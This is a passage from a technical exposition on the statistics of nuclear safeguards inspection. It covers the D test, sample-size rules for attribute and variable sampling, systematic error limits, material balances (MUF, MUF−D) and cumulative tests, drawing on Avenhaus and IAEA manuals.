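Each measurement then gives the inspector equally strong evidence, whether it is of a can or a drum. Even an inspector who knew this plan could not raise the detection probability by dividing the 20 measurements differently. The saddle point therefore includes the sample sizes as well as the test. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the solution is the same regardless of which side chooses first. The inspector could announce how many cans and drums it would measure without helping a declarant who follows a class-specific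 plan.

The formulas can also give the number of measurements needed for a target detection probability. Let *u* = U(1 − α) + U(1 − β), which is 3.29 when α and β are both 5%. The inspector needs

*C* = *u*²(Σ *N*ᵢσᵢ√*c*ᵢ)²/*M*².

For equal costs and a total of 200 g, this comes to 25 measurements. Because the formula divides by *M*², halving the amount to be detected roughly quadruples the number of measurements, to about 97. But the formula assigns 65 of these to the drums, and there are only 50. The inspector would have to measure all the drums and 81 of the cans, or 131 of the plant's 150 items.

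Avenhaus warns in *Material Accountability* (1977) that similar formulas ignore the limit *n*ᵢ ≤ *N*ᵢ, and that the inspector may need a numerical solution when their results exceed it. According to the book's history of the allocation problem, Stewart first minimised the variance of *D* for fixed falsifications, treating the sample sizes as continuous. Bouchey and colleagues later kept the sample sizes to whole numbers by using dynamic programming, which builds a solution in stages.

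Treating sample sizes as continuous can also make them impossibly small. At Hanau, the inspector could check three of the classes by destructive analysis, a precise chemical method that uses up material. For a 95% chance of detecting a 35 kg falsification in these classes, the formulas give a total of 0.29 measurements. But the inspector needs at least one measurement in every class, because *D* requires an average difference for each. If the inspector never measures a class, the declarant can put the whole falsification there.

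### Error that larger samples do not reduce

Suppose all differences in class *i* also share a systematic error with standard deviation τᵢ. This error combines the systematic errors of the declarant's and the inspector's measurements. The inspector knows τᵢ but not the value of the error, and the systematic errors in different classes are independent.

The average difference in a class now has variance σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ + τᵢ². Repeating the earlier argument with this variance leads to the D statistic again, with the same detection formula but a larger *V*:

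*V* = Σ *N*ᵢ²σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ + Σ *N*ᵢ²τᵢ².

The second sum does not contain the sample sizes, so the best way to divide the measurements does not change. But the declarant's best *m*ᵢ is now proportional to *N*ᵢ(σᵢ²/*n*ᵢ + τᵢ²), which moves more of the falsification into classes with a large systematic error.

However many items the inspector measures, the detection probability cannot exceed

Φ(*M*/√(Σ *N*ᵢ²τᵢ²) − U(1 − α)).

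If the systematic error in the example is half as large as the random error (τ = 0.5 g for the cans and 2 g for the drums), the detection probability with seven cans and 13 drums drops from 91% to 46%. Measuring all 150 items raises it only to 53%. If the two parties halved their systematic errors and the inspector still measured 20 items, it would be 74%. Spending on calibration would therefore help more here than paying for extra measurements.

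The required effort is now

*C* = *u*²(Σ *N*ᵢσᵢ√*c*ᵢ)²/(*M*² − *u*² Σ *N*ᵢ²τᵢ²).

As the total *M* approaches *u*√(Σ *N*ᵢ²τᵢ²) from above, the denominator approaches zero and the required effort grows without limit. No amount of measuring will give the target detection probability if *M* is smaller than this value.

The Hanau plant was close to this limit. Avenhaus and colleagues calculated how well an inspector could detect falsification in the five classes not under seal, using nondestructive instruments, which leave the item intact. With α at 5%, detecting a falsification of 35 kg of uranium-235 with 95% probability would take about 20.5 hours of measuring. *D* would then have a standard deviation of 10.6 kg. Their error figures imply that systematic error alone accounts for 10.4 kg of this (random and systematic errors add as squares). Multiplying 10.4 kg by 3.29 gives a limit of about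 34 kg, so the inspector could not detect a falsification of 33 kg with 95% probability however long the measuring continued.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Even unlimited measurements with these instruments would have only about a 78% chance of detecting a falsification of 25 kg.

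One class, the 2,539 batches of intermediate products, accounts for more than four fifths of the systematic variance in *D*. These batches contained 334 kg of uranium-235, and each party could measure them only with a systematic error of 2%. If the inspector had a perfect instrument for this class, the limit for 95% detection would fall only from 34 kg to about 26 kg, because the declared figures would still contain the declarant's systematic error. The inspector has to allow for that error to avoid accusing an honest plant.

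These calculations assume that the inspector uses one measurement method in each class. If the inspector has both chemical analysis and nondestructive instruments, the declarant can falsify some classes by small amounts that only chemical analysis is likely to reveal, and others by larger amounts. The lemma would give a single best test on all the data together. But chemical results arrive at a different time from the others, so Avenhaus and colleagues use a separate D test for each method. In the class-specific model the two tests are independent, so the probability that both miss the falsification is the product of their separate miss probabilities. Using two tests also raises the overall false-alarm probability, to almost 10% if each test has an α of 5%.

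### What is known when the declarant can choose item by item

In the class-specific model, it doesn't matter which cans the inspector draws, because the declarant has altered all of them equally. Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, study a problem in which the draw can matter. The inspector checks a sample of *k* of the *n* figures the declarant reports. They prove that the D test is optimal when the inspector checks all the figures (*k* = *n*) or only one (*k* = 1), and they find the declarant's best falsification in both cases. They then use the *k* = 1 result to prove that the D test is also optimal for any sample size if the total falsification is low.

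In the simplest case, *k* = 1, the inspector has only one difference, so a threshold on it is the best test against every plan of overstatement, as with a single container, and *D* is just the difference multiplied by *n*. The declarant's best plan depends on the total it wants. Suppose there are three items, σ is 1 g and α is 5%. If the declarant wants 3 g, taking 1 g from each item gives a detection probability of 26%, compared with 34% for taking everything from one item. If it wants 4 g, the probability is 38% for taking equal amounts from each item and 36% for taking everything from one. For larger totals, the declarant also does better to falsify only one item and risk the inspector drawing it.

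For samples between these extremes, the result can fail. Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski found strong numerical evidence, but no proof, that the D test is no longer optimal when the inspector checks two figures out of three and the total falsification is high. Two student theses from 1983 at the German armed forces university in Munich, which Avenhaus cites in *Data Verification*, had already considered a plant with three stores of which the inspector checks two.

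A calculation for three equally measurable items suggests why the D test has difficulty. Suppose again that σ is 1 g and α is 5%, and that the declarant takes 5 g from one item. If the inspector draws that item and one other, the second difference contains only error, and adding it to the first makes the theft harder to detect. The D test detects this plan 66% of the time, while separate limits on the two differences detect it 68% of the time. But separate limits would detect an even division of the 5 g only 62% of the time, compared with 76% for the D test. An inspector who wants the best guarantee needs some other test, and its form may depend on *M*, in which case the inspector could no longer use one test for every total.

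*D* is optimal for any total if the declarant must treat all the items in a class alike and the inspector measures some items in every class. If the declarant can treat items in the same class differently, the proof for samples of intermediate size covers only low totals.

The IAEA's sampling plans assume that the inspector tests each item separately and investigates any difference above a threshold. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues examine whether also applying a D test to each class would allow the IAEA to take smaller samples without reducing the detection probability. They add the D test because it is better than the item-by-item tests at detecting small falsifications spread over many items.

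## A few large falsifications or many small ones

The D test is optimal against a declarant who has to alter every item in a class by the same amount, but a real declarant can choose how many items to alter. Suppose the inspector checks only the 100 cans of powder from the last example, again measuring ten, with a standard deviation of 1 g and an α of 5%. *D* then has a standard deviation of 32 g, and the inspector raises an alarm if it exceeds 52 g. A declarant who takes 2 g from every can, or 200 g in all, escapes detection about one time in a million.

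Suppose the declarant instead takes 50 g from each of four cans chosen at random. The chance that all four are among the 90 cans the inspector does not measure is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) = 0.65.

When the sample contains no altered cans, the ten measurements are the same as an honest declarant would produce, so any test with an α of 5% raises an alarm only 5% of the time. No test can therefore detect this plan with a probability above 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.05, or 38%. The D test already reaches this limit, because a single altered can in the sample adds 500 g to *D*. To detect the plan more often, the inspector needs to measure more cans, because a different statistic would not help.

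The saddle-point proof for the D test relied on *D* having the same variance under every plan. This is no longer true. If the declarant alters *r* of the *N* items in a class by *m* each, the mean of *D* is still the total taken, but its variance is

(*N*²/*n*)[σ² + *m*²(*r*/*N*)(1 − *r*/*N*)(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)].

The second term comes from the random selection of the sample. For the four cans, it raises the standard deviation of *D* from 32 g to 297 g.

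This extra variance doesn't always help the declarant. In their study of the Hanau fuel plant, Avenhaus and colleagues treat *D* as normally distributed and compare altering all the items with altering only some. If the total taken is below the alarm threshold, a wider spread makes an alarm more likely, so the declarant should alter every item slightly. If the total is above the threshold, a wider spread makes an alarm less likely, so the declarant should make a few large alterations. The better strategy changes at a detection probability of 50%. But the normal approximation is poor when the declarant alters very few items. For the four cans, it gives a detection probability of 69%, but the true figure is 38%.

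The size of the items limits this gamble, since the declarant can't take more from a can than it holds. If each can held 200 g, the declarant could take 200 g by emptying one can, which would have a 90% chance of not being sampled. If each held 10 g, the declarant would have to empty 20 cans, and the chance that none of them would be sampled would be under 10%.

### The chance of drawing a falsified item

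In attribute sampling, the inspector checks only whether each sampled item is clearly wrong. In variable sampling, which includes the D test, the inspector measures each sampled item and uses the size of its difference from the declared value. Attribute sampling can be very crude. The IAEA manual of 1982 gives the example of tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. A correctly declared item almost never fails such a check, so α is close to zero and the inspector can count a single failure as detection.

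Suppose the declarant has emptied *r* of *N* items and the inspector draws *n* at random. The first emptied item is among the *N* − *n* unmeasured ones with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*, or 1 − *n*/*N*. If it is, *N* − *n* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 items are unmeasured, so the second emptied item also escapes with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1). Continuing in this way gives the miss probability:

β = (1 − *n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/(*N* − 1)) … (1 − *n*/(*N* − *r* + 1)).

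This is the probability of drawing no emptied items under the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If *n* is larger than *N* − *r*, the sample must include an emptied item, so β is zero.

None of the factors is larger than the first, so β is at most (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*. Setting this upper limit equal to the miss probability the inspector will accept gives *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*r*)). Let *x* now stand for the content of one item and *G* for the total the inspector wants to detect. A declarant who empties items has to empty *G*/*x* of them, so

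*n* = *N*(1 − β^(*x*/*G*)).

This is the IAEA's rule for attribute sampling, with the result rounded up.

For example, suppose a store has 200 containers, each with 0.5 kg of plutonium. The inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, which the IAEA treats as a significant quantity of plutonium. To remove that much, the declarant would have to empty 16 containers. Since 0.1^(1/16) is 0.866, the rule gives a sample size of 200 × (1 − 0.866) = 26.8, which rounds up to 27 containers.

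The exact miss probability is 8.9% with 27 containers and 9.8% with 26, so 26 would have been enough. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr show that the exact formula saves at most three samples in any case relevant to safeguards. They recommend it mainly where samples are expensive.

The approximation becomes exact if the inspector selects each item independently with probability *n*/*N* instead of drawing a fixed number. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) compares the two methods for audits of private data. They perform about equally well when few items are bad. But with 50 bad items out of 100 and a sampling rate of 1%, a fixed sample of one finds a bad item 50% of the time, while independent selection finds one only 39.5% of the time because it often draws nothing.

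The sample has to be much larger if each item holds a large share of *G*. If the 200 containers held 8 kg each, the declarant would need to empty only one, and the inspector would have to check 180 of them for the same 90% chance of detection. A modest sample is enough when items are small compared with *G*. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist 2017), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes a reactor with 100 fuel assemblies of low-enriched uranium. A significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 15 assemblies, and the inspector checks five. The target is only 50%, compared with 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment before use in a weapon.

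### Dividing the loss between classes

With several classes, the IAEA applies the rule to each one separately, always using the full amount *G*:

*n*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ(1 − β^(*x*ᵢ/*G*)).

If the declarant takes a little from each class, the probability of detection in any one class is low, but these probabilities combine to give exactly the overall protection the inspector wanted.

Suppose the declarant takes *G*ᵢ from class *i* by emptying *G*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ items. The rule makes 1 − *n*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ equal to β^(*x*ᵢ/*G*), so the approximate probability that the sample from this class misses all the emptied items is

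(1 − *n*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ)^(*G*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ) = β^((*x*ᵢ/*G*)(*G*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ)) = β^(*G*ᵢ/*G*).

The inspector draws each class's sample independently, so the overall miss probability is the product of these terms. Their exponents sum to Σ *G*ᵢ/*G* = 1, so the product is β however the declarant divides *G*. The exact miss probability varies slightly between plans but never exceeds β.

The IAEA manual illustrates this with a fuel fabrication plant that has seven classes of items, a *G* of 1,500 kg of uranium and a β of 5%. In one plan, the declarant takes 400 kg, 1,000 kg and 100 kg from three of the classes. The probabilities of missing each falsification are 45%, 14% and 81%, so the probability of missing all three is their product, 4.9%. For two other plans, the probability of missing every falsification is 4.4% and 4.3%.

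The inspector can't save effort by dividing the sample differently among the classes. Each kilogram taken from class *i* multiplies the miss probability by (1 − *n*ᵢ/*N*ᵢ)^(1/*x*ᵢ), and the rule makes this factor the same in every class. If the inspector took a smaller sample from a class that held at least *G*, the declarant could take all of *G* from that class and the miss probability would exceed β. Once the inspector has fixed β and *G*, the cost of checking items therefore doesn't affect the division, although it did affect the best division of measurements for the D test.

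When *x*ᵢ is much smaller than *G*, the rule is close to *n*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ln(1/β)/*G*, so the sample size for each class is roughly proportional to the amount of material in the class. At the IAEA's fuel plant, one class has 12,000 items of 20 kg and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg. Each class contains about 240,000 kg, and the rule gives them samples of 470 and 475.

The rule assumes that all the items in a class have the same content. Jaech and Donoho (1989) point out in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely quite true. Suppose half of the 200 plutonium containers hold 0.3 kg and the other half hold 0.7 kg. The average is still 0.5 kg, so the inspector still checks 27. But the declarant can now get 8 kg by emptying 12 of the fuller containers, which raises the miss probability from 9% to 17%. *Consequences of non-zero item variability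 on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* studies this strategy of emptying as few items as possible. The remedy in this example takes only one more measurement. If the inspector treats the two kinds of container as separate classes, the rule gives samples of nine and 19.

### Items that are only partly falsified

A declarant who expects a crude check can leave enough material in each item to pass it. Inspectors therefore plan for three sizes of falsification, which they call defects. In Geist's definitions, a gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing, a partial defect leaves a substantial part in place, and a bias defect removes only a small fraction. An inspector can find gross defects with a radiation instrument that detects whether nuclear material is present. Finding partial defects requires a radiation measurement accurate to about 10%, and finding bias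 defects requires chemical analysis accurate to better than 1%.

The IAEA manual uses a simple model of the crude instrument. It assumes that the instrument always detects a loss of more than a fraction *g* of an item's content, and never detects a smaller one. A declarant who stays just below this limit needs to alter *G*/(*gx*) items. There are more altered items to find, so the inspector needs to measure fewer with the precise instrument:

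*n* = *N*(1 − β^(*gx*/*G*)).

For the 12,000 items of 20 kg, a limit of 20% requires 96 precise measurements in addition to the 470 crude checks. The manual suggests setting *g* at four standard deviations of the crude instrument's error. This is deliberately pessimistic, since the instrument would often detect smaller losses. Sanborn showed that a better approximation allows smaller samples and is still conservative.

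Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe a more realistic model that the agency uses. The inspector raises an alarm if any measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared one. Let δ be the standard deviation as a fraction of the item's content. If the declarant spreads *G* equally over *r* items, each loses a fraction *f* = *G*/(*rx*), and the chance that one measurement of an altered item fails to reveal the loss is

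*b* = Φ((3δ − *f*)/((1 − *f*)δ)).

The factor 1 − *f* appears because the error shrinks along with the remaining content. If the sample contains *j* altered items and their errors are independent, all of them pass with probability *b*^*j*. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of drawing exactly *j*. Writing C(*a*, *c*) for the number of ways to choose *c* things from *a*, the overall miss probability is

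β = Σ *b*^*j* × C(*r*, *j*) C(*N* − *r*, *n* − *j*)/C(*N*, *n*),

where the sum runs over all possible values of *j*. The declarant chooses the *r* that makes this largest.

The next table gives this model's miss probability for four ways of taking 8 kg of plutonium from the 200 containers of 0.5 kg each. The cheap instrument has an error of 10% and the precise one an error of 1%.

| Measurements | 16 containers emptied | 50 lose 32% each | 90 lose 18% each | all 200 lose 8% each |
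|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cheap | 9% | 1% | 43% | 80% |
| 24 cheap and 3 precise | 9% | under 1% | 8% | almost 0 |
| 27 precise | 9% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the inspector has only the cheap instrument, the declarant does best by taking a little from every container. Replacing three of the 27 cheap measurements with precise ones is enough to restore the 90% detection probability, however many containers the declarant alters. With only two precise measurements, the declarant could alter about 90 containers and escape detection 14% of the time. Making all 27 measurements precise would waste money, because it would not reduce the 9% chance of missing all 16 empty containers.

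An honest declarant would set off a false alarm about 3.6% of the time in this scheme, since each of the 27 measurements has a 0.13% chance of crossing the limit.

Geist gives a similar plan for 200 items of 5 kg, a *G* of 75 kg and a target of 50%. The agency's software assigns six measurements to gross defects, three to partial defects and one to bias defects. The rule for emptied items alone gives the same total of ten. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, build plans in the same way. They first calculate the total sample for gross defects, then work out how many of those measurements the inspector should make with the more precise instrument. Franklin (1988), in *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification*, gives an algorithm for any number of precision levels that also accounts for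 how much the less precise measurements help detect smaller defects.

The assumption of independent errors matters here because a systematic error affects every container in the same way. If the cheap instrument has a systematic error of +10%, most containers that have each lost 18% will pass. Lu and colleagues therefore make the more cautious assumption in their basic method, that errors are systematic, and treat random errors separately.

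The result that the division between classes does not matter also no longer holds when items can be partially falsified. Bevill and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures for an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. Their formula gives a detection probability of at least about 16% if the declarant takes a full significant quantity from a single class. But an enriched cylinder holds only 80% of a significant quantity, so taking everything from that class means altering at least two cylinders. The best plan they found for the declarant was to take nearly everything in one enriched cylinder and the remaining fifth of the significant quantity from the depleted stock, which reduces the detection probability to 11.2%.

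This plan was found by computer search because the detection probability can have several local minima and jumps when the best number of altered items changes. The search covers only a grid of possible divisions, so the declarant may have a slightly better plan between the grid points. Any error in the calculated detection probability therefore makes it too high.

### Combining large and small differences

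As in the earlier example with three items, separate limits are better at detecting a few large alterations and the D test is better at detecting many small ones, but the gap can be wider than it was there. Suppose the declarant takes only 40 g from the 100 cans of powder, and the inspector again measures ten with an α of 5%. The table gives the detection probabilities.

| Alarm if | 0.4 g from each of 100 cans | 4 g from each of ten cans |
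|---|---|---|
| *D* exceeds 52 g | 35% | 38% |
| any difference exceeds 2.57 g | 14% | 66% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test against either plan. For the second, the inspector doesn't know whether a given can in the sample is one of the altered ones. The difference *z* for that can therefore comes from a mixture of two distributions. With probability 1 − *p*, where *p* = *r*/*N*, it contains only error, and with probability *p* it is also shifted by the amount *m* that the declarant took. The likelihood ratio for one can is

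1 − *p* + *p* exp(*m*(*z* − *m*/2)/σ²).

If the sample is a small part of the stock, the cans in it are nearly independent, and the inspector can multiply their ratios to get the ratio for the whole sample. (The exact calculation averages over all the possible sets of altered cans in the sample.)

For the plan of taking 0.4 g from every can, *p* is 1, and each extra gram of difference multiplies the ratio by about 1.5, whichever can it comes from. For the plan of taking 4 g from ten cans, *p* is 0.1, and the ratio for one can depends very unevenly on the difference:

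| Difference for one can | Ratio if all cans lose 0.4 g | Ratio if ten cans lose 4 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 1 g | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 g | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 g | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 g | 4.6 | 299 |

If all ten differences were exactly 1 g, their ratios would multiply to 25 for the first plan, which is fairly strong evidence of falsification, and to 0.36 for the second, which favours honesty. If one difference were 4 g and the other nine were zero, the result would be 2.2 for the first plan and 116 for the second.

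When *m* is small compared with σ, the logarithm of the mixture ratio rises almost linearly with each difference, so the best test is close to the D test. When *m* is several times σ, a difference counts for little until it passes a threshold, beyond which it outweighs all the others. The best test is then close to attribute sampling, in which one clearly wrong item is enough to raise an alarm.

The declarant chooses *p* and *m*, so the inspector would again have to work out the declarant's best plan first. Avenhaus and colleagues could not find a complete analytical solution when the declarant may alter only some of the items, so they assumed that the inspector would use the D test, then solved the narrower problem of choosing the sample sizes and the falsification.

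The IAEA manual avoids the mixture by calculating two sample sizes for the precise instrument in each class and using the larger. One is for finding at least one partial defect item by item, and the other is for detecting small defects with *D*. For the second calculation, planners commonly assume that uneven falsification makes the random variance of *D* four times what it would be for an honest declarant, which corresponds to altering half the items by about 3.5 standard deviations each. In the example with four cans and 50 g from each, the variance was 88 times as large, but under the manual's method the item-by-item checks cover falsifications of that size. The manual reports that limited calculations in which the declarant could freely choose how many items to alter and by how much led to basically the same inspection plans.

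## Material balances and reports that cover a missing amount

The tests so far compare the declared content of an item with what the inspector measures in it. A declarant can evade them all by removing material and then truthfully declaring what is left. If the operator takes 20 g from each of 100 containers and lowers the listed masses to match, every declared figure is correct, and *D* is zero apart from measurement error. Detecting the loss requires comparing the listed total with the amount of plutonium the plant should have, given its earlier inventory and what has since entered and left.

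This comparison can also detect a hidden stock, but only if the plutonium in it was once recorded in the books. For example, if the operator fills a 101st container with plutonium from the declared stock and keeps it in another building, the material balance will be short by that amount.

### The balance and its test

A material balance applies to a fixed area, such as one plant, and a fixed period, such as a quarter. The operator measures the opening inventory *I*₀, adds everything that enters the area and subtracts everything that leaves it, including waste. If *F* is this net flow, *I*₀ + *F* is the book inventory, the amount that should be there at the end. The operator then measures the closing inventory *I*₁ and subtracts it. The result is the material unaccounted for:

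MUF = *I*₀ + *F* − *I*₁.

In *Material Accountability*, Avenhaus calls the term "material unaccounted for" misleading, because the operator has usually accounted for the material, though with measurement errors. But by 1977 too many treaties and papers already used the term for it to be changed.

Suppose a plant starts a quarter with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 115 kg. The book inventory is 205 kg. If the operator finds 202 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. According to the US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material unaccounted for*, MUF should be zero in a plant that handles only separate items, so any other value points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. A plant that processes material in bulk should expect a nonzero MUF because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the processing.

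If the errors in the three terms are independent, their variances add:

σ² = var(*I*₀) + var(*F*) + var(*I*₁).

Unmeasured random losses, such as powder that sticks in pipes, add a fourth variance. If each inventory has a standard deviation of 2 kg, the net flow has one of 1 kg, and there are no such losses, then σ is 3 kg. MUF has mean 0 if the declarant is honest, and mean *M* if the declarant removes an amount *M* and reports truthfully. As with a single container, the inspector raises an alarm if MUF exceeds σU(1 − α), and the detection probability is Φ(*M*/σ − U(1 − α)).

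With α at 5%, the MUF of 3 kg is below the threshold of 4.9 kg. The test would detect the removal of 8 kg, a significant quantity of plutonium, 85% of the time. The amount removed would have to be 9.9 kg for the test to detect it 95% of the time. These figures hold only if the operator measures every term. An operator who calculated the waste as the amount missing from the other terms would always report a MUF of zero.

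### Two ways to hide a removal

A declarant who removes material can report truthfully and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. Inspectors call this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The declarant can also falsify a report so that the balance closes, by overstating the closing inventory or the shipments, or by understating the opening inventory or the receipts.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's statistical manual (IAEA, 1982) illustrates material balances and reports that cover a missing amount with an invented plant that has an opening inventory of 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but the declarant has removed 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes no measurement errors and an inspector who measures everything.

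The manual gives each part of *D* the same sign as the corresponding term in MUF. It adds the differences between declared and measured values for the opening inventory and receipts, and subtracts them for shipments and the closing inventory. *D* therefore shows how much the false reports have changed MUF.

| What the declarant reports | MUF | *D* | MUF − *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true closing inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
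| a closing inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| a closing inventory of 630 and shipments of 820 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| an opening inventory of 900 and a closing inventory of 560 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

In the last case, the declarant also understates the closing inventory, so that the false opening figure will seem to come from an instrument that always reads low. MUF − *D* still equals the amount removed, as it does for any combination of true and false reports on material that the inspector can measure.

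### Correcting the declarant's balance

If the inspector measures everything, MUF − *D* is the balance it would calculate from its own figures alone. If it measures only samples, MUF − *D* is based on the declarant's totals, corrected by the average difference the inspector finds in each class.

The variance of MUF − *D* depends on how the two statistics are related. Consider a class of *N* items of which the inspector measures *n*, and let *s*² be the variance of the declarant's random error for one item. MUF contains the sum of all *N* errors, which has variance *Ns*². *D* contains the sum of the *n* sampled errors multiplied by *N*/*n*, so the covariance of the two sums is (*N*/*n*)*ns*², which is also *Ns*². The declarant's systematic error enters both statistics in full. The covariance of MUF and *D* is therefore equal to the variance of MUF, and

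var(MUF − *D*) = var(MUF) + var(*D*) − 2var(MUF) = var(*D*) − var(MUF).

If the two parties share a systematic error, for instance because they take samples with the same equipment, the inspector's data cannot correct it, so twice its contribution to var(MUF) has to be added.

The manual applies this to a plant that makes low-enriched uranium fuel. The standard deviation is 212 kg for MUF, 293 kg for *D*, and 202 kg for MUF − *D*. The corrected balance is slightly more precise than the declarant's own, partly because the declarant's systematic errors cancel.

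Inspectors could also test the two statistics separately. *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes a procedure in which the inspector first tests *D*. If the difference is not significant, the inspector accepts the declarant's data and uses them to test MUF.

The next table compares the two approaches for the removal of 600 kg from the fuel plant, with a total α of 5%. Each separate test has an α of 2.5%, and any falsification is class-specific.

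| Test | 600 kg left in MUF | 200 kg left in MUF, 400 kg falsified | 600 kg falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* and MUF separately | 83% | 43% | 56% |
| MUF − *D* | 91% | 91% | 91% |

If MUF and *D* are tested separately, a declarant can divide the removal so that neither statistic is very large. This does not work against MUF − *D*, because its mean is the total amount removed, however the declarant divides it.

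The result for jointly normal observations shows that no other test based on MUF and *D* offers a better guarantee. MUF and −*D* can be treated as two observations whose means add up to M. The test at the saddle point adds them, which gives MUF − *D*. If the parties share no errors, the declarant's best plan is to falsify everything and leave nothing in MUF. MUF then contains no sign of the theft, but it is still useful to the inspector because both MUF and *D* contain the declarant's measurement errors, so subtracting one from the other removes noise.

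A test with this kind of guarantee can be less likely than other tests to detect a particular plan. At a plant in the manual that makes mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, the standard deviation is 3.3 kg of plutonium for MUF and 4.6 kg for MUF − *D*. With a total false alarm probability of 2.5%, separate tests would detect 8 kg left in MUF 59% of the time, compared with 41% for MUF − *D*. But if the declarant falsified data to cover about two thirds of the 8 kg and left the rest in MUF, separate tests would detect the loss only 19% of the time.

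These percentages assume that falsification doesn't change the variance of *D*. But the variance can grow enormously when the declarant alters only a few items, as in the example of four altered cans. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* (1987) warns that detection probabilities can be "far too optimistic" if planners use the standard deviation for an honest declarant and assume a normal distribution.

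The manual therefore combines the MUF − *D* test with item-by-item checks for larger falsifications. For the low-enriched fuel plant and a goal of 1,500 kg, it calculates a miss probability of 2% if the declarant uses only small falsifications and diversion into MUF, and 5% if it uses only larger falsifications. The declarant does best by mixing the methods, hiding 1,050 kg with larger falsifications and leaving 450 kg in MUF, which raises the miss probability to 7%.

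### Why successive balances are correlated

The closing inventory of one quarter is the opening inventory of the next. If the operator measures it 2 kg too high, the first MUF is 2 kg too low and the second is 2 kg too high. When the other errors are independent,

cov(MUF₁, MUF₂) = −var(*I*₁).

In the example with a σ of 3 kg, the covariance is −4 kg² and the correlation is −0.44. A large positive MUF after a large negative one is therefore weaker evidence of theft than the same MUF on its own.

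When the inspector adds up the balances for a year, every inventory except the first and last cancels:

MUF₁ + MUF₂ + MUF₃ + MUF₄ = *I*₀ + *F*₁ + *F*₂ + *F*₃ + *F*₄ − *I*₄.

If the errors in the quarterly flows are independent, the sum of the four balances has a variance of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 kg² and a standard deviation of 3.5 kg, slightly more than for a single quarter. If the four balances were uncorrelated, the standard deviation would be 6 kg.

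Another approach is to remove the correlation between successive MUFs. Avenhaus describes a method by K. B. Stewart, who also proposed the *D* statistic. At the end of a quarter, the operator has two estimates of what is in the plant, the book inventory and the physical inventory. Stewart starts the next quarter with an average of the two, each weighted in inverse proportion to its variance. After the first quarter, the variance is 5 kg² for the book inventory and 4 kg² for the physical inventory. The average has a standard deviation of 1.5 kg, compared with 2 kg for the physical inventory alone, and the next MUF is uncorrelated with the first.

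Because the average includes the book inventory, part of a loss in one quarter reappears in the next. With these figures, 4/9 of an amount missing in the first quarter reappears in the second. Sandia Labs' *Historical context*, part of the documentation for a safeguards software package, describes a related statistic called SITMUF, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

### The cumulative test

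Avenhaus and Zamir's result for jointly normal observations applies if the inspector judges all the balances together at the end and the declarant fixes its whole plan at the start. The best test then compares the sum of the balances with a threshold, and is known as the cumulative or CUMUF test. It does not use the inventories taken in between, although they cost money and contain information.

To remove 8 kg over the four quarters in the example, the declarant's best plan is to take about 3.3 kg in the first quarter, 0.7 kg in each of the next two and 3.3 kg in the last. The amount for each quarter is proportional to the covariance between that quarter's MUF and the sum of all four. The likelihood ratio for testing against this plan depends only on that sum, so the intermediate inventories give the inspector no further information.

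Against other plans they can be valuable. The following table compares the cumulative test with two others at an overall α of 5%.

| Test | 2 kg taken each quarter | 8 kg taken in the second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| sum of the four balances | 75% | 75% |
| each quarter's balance separately | 22% | 69% |
| GEMUF | 47% | 83% |

GEMUF, a test included in Sandia Labs' software, multiplies the series of balances by the inverse of its covariance matrix and then by the series again. The result is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the pattern of losses that best fits the data, so the test follows the principle that Neyman and Pearson proposed for cases where different alternatives have different best tests. It detects a sudden theft well. But it also reacts to apparent gains of material, which take up part of the permitted false alarm rate and make it worse at detecting a slow theft.

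Avenhaus and Zamir then allow the inspector to raise an alarm after either of two periods. They assume that the time of detection doesn't matter, that each side loses the same amount from an alarm however much the declarant has taken, and that a declarant who has begun a theft must finish it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, the inspector never raises an alarm after the first period and applies the cumulative test after the second. Under these assumptions, the inspector loses nothing by waiting, and the second balance improves the evidence. Avenhaus and Zamir expect the same result for more than two periods but do not prove it for this sequential game.

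### When early detection matters

The assumption that time doesn't matter fits badly with the aim of nuclear safeguards, which is "timely detection". A state that has removed enough plutonium for a bomb may have built one before a statistical test at the end of the year.

Avenhaus and Zamir add a loss for the inspector proportional to the amount taken in the first period. They also let the declarant see the first period's material unaccounted for (MUF) before it decides whether to complete the theft.

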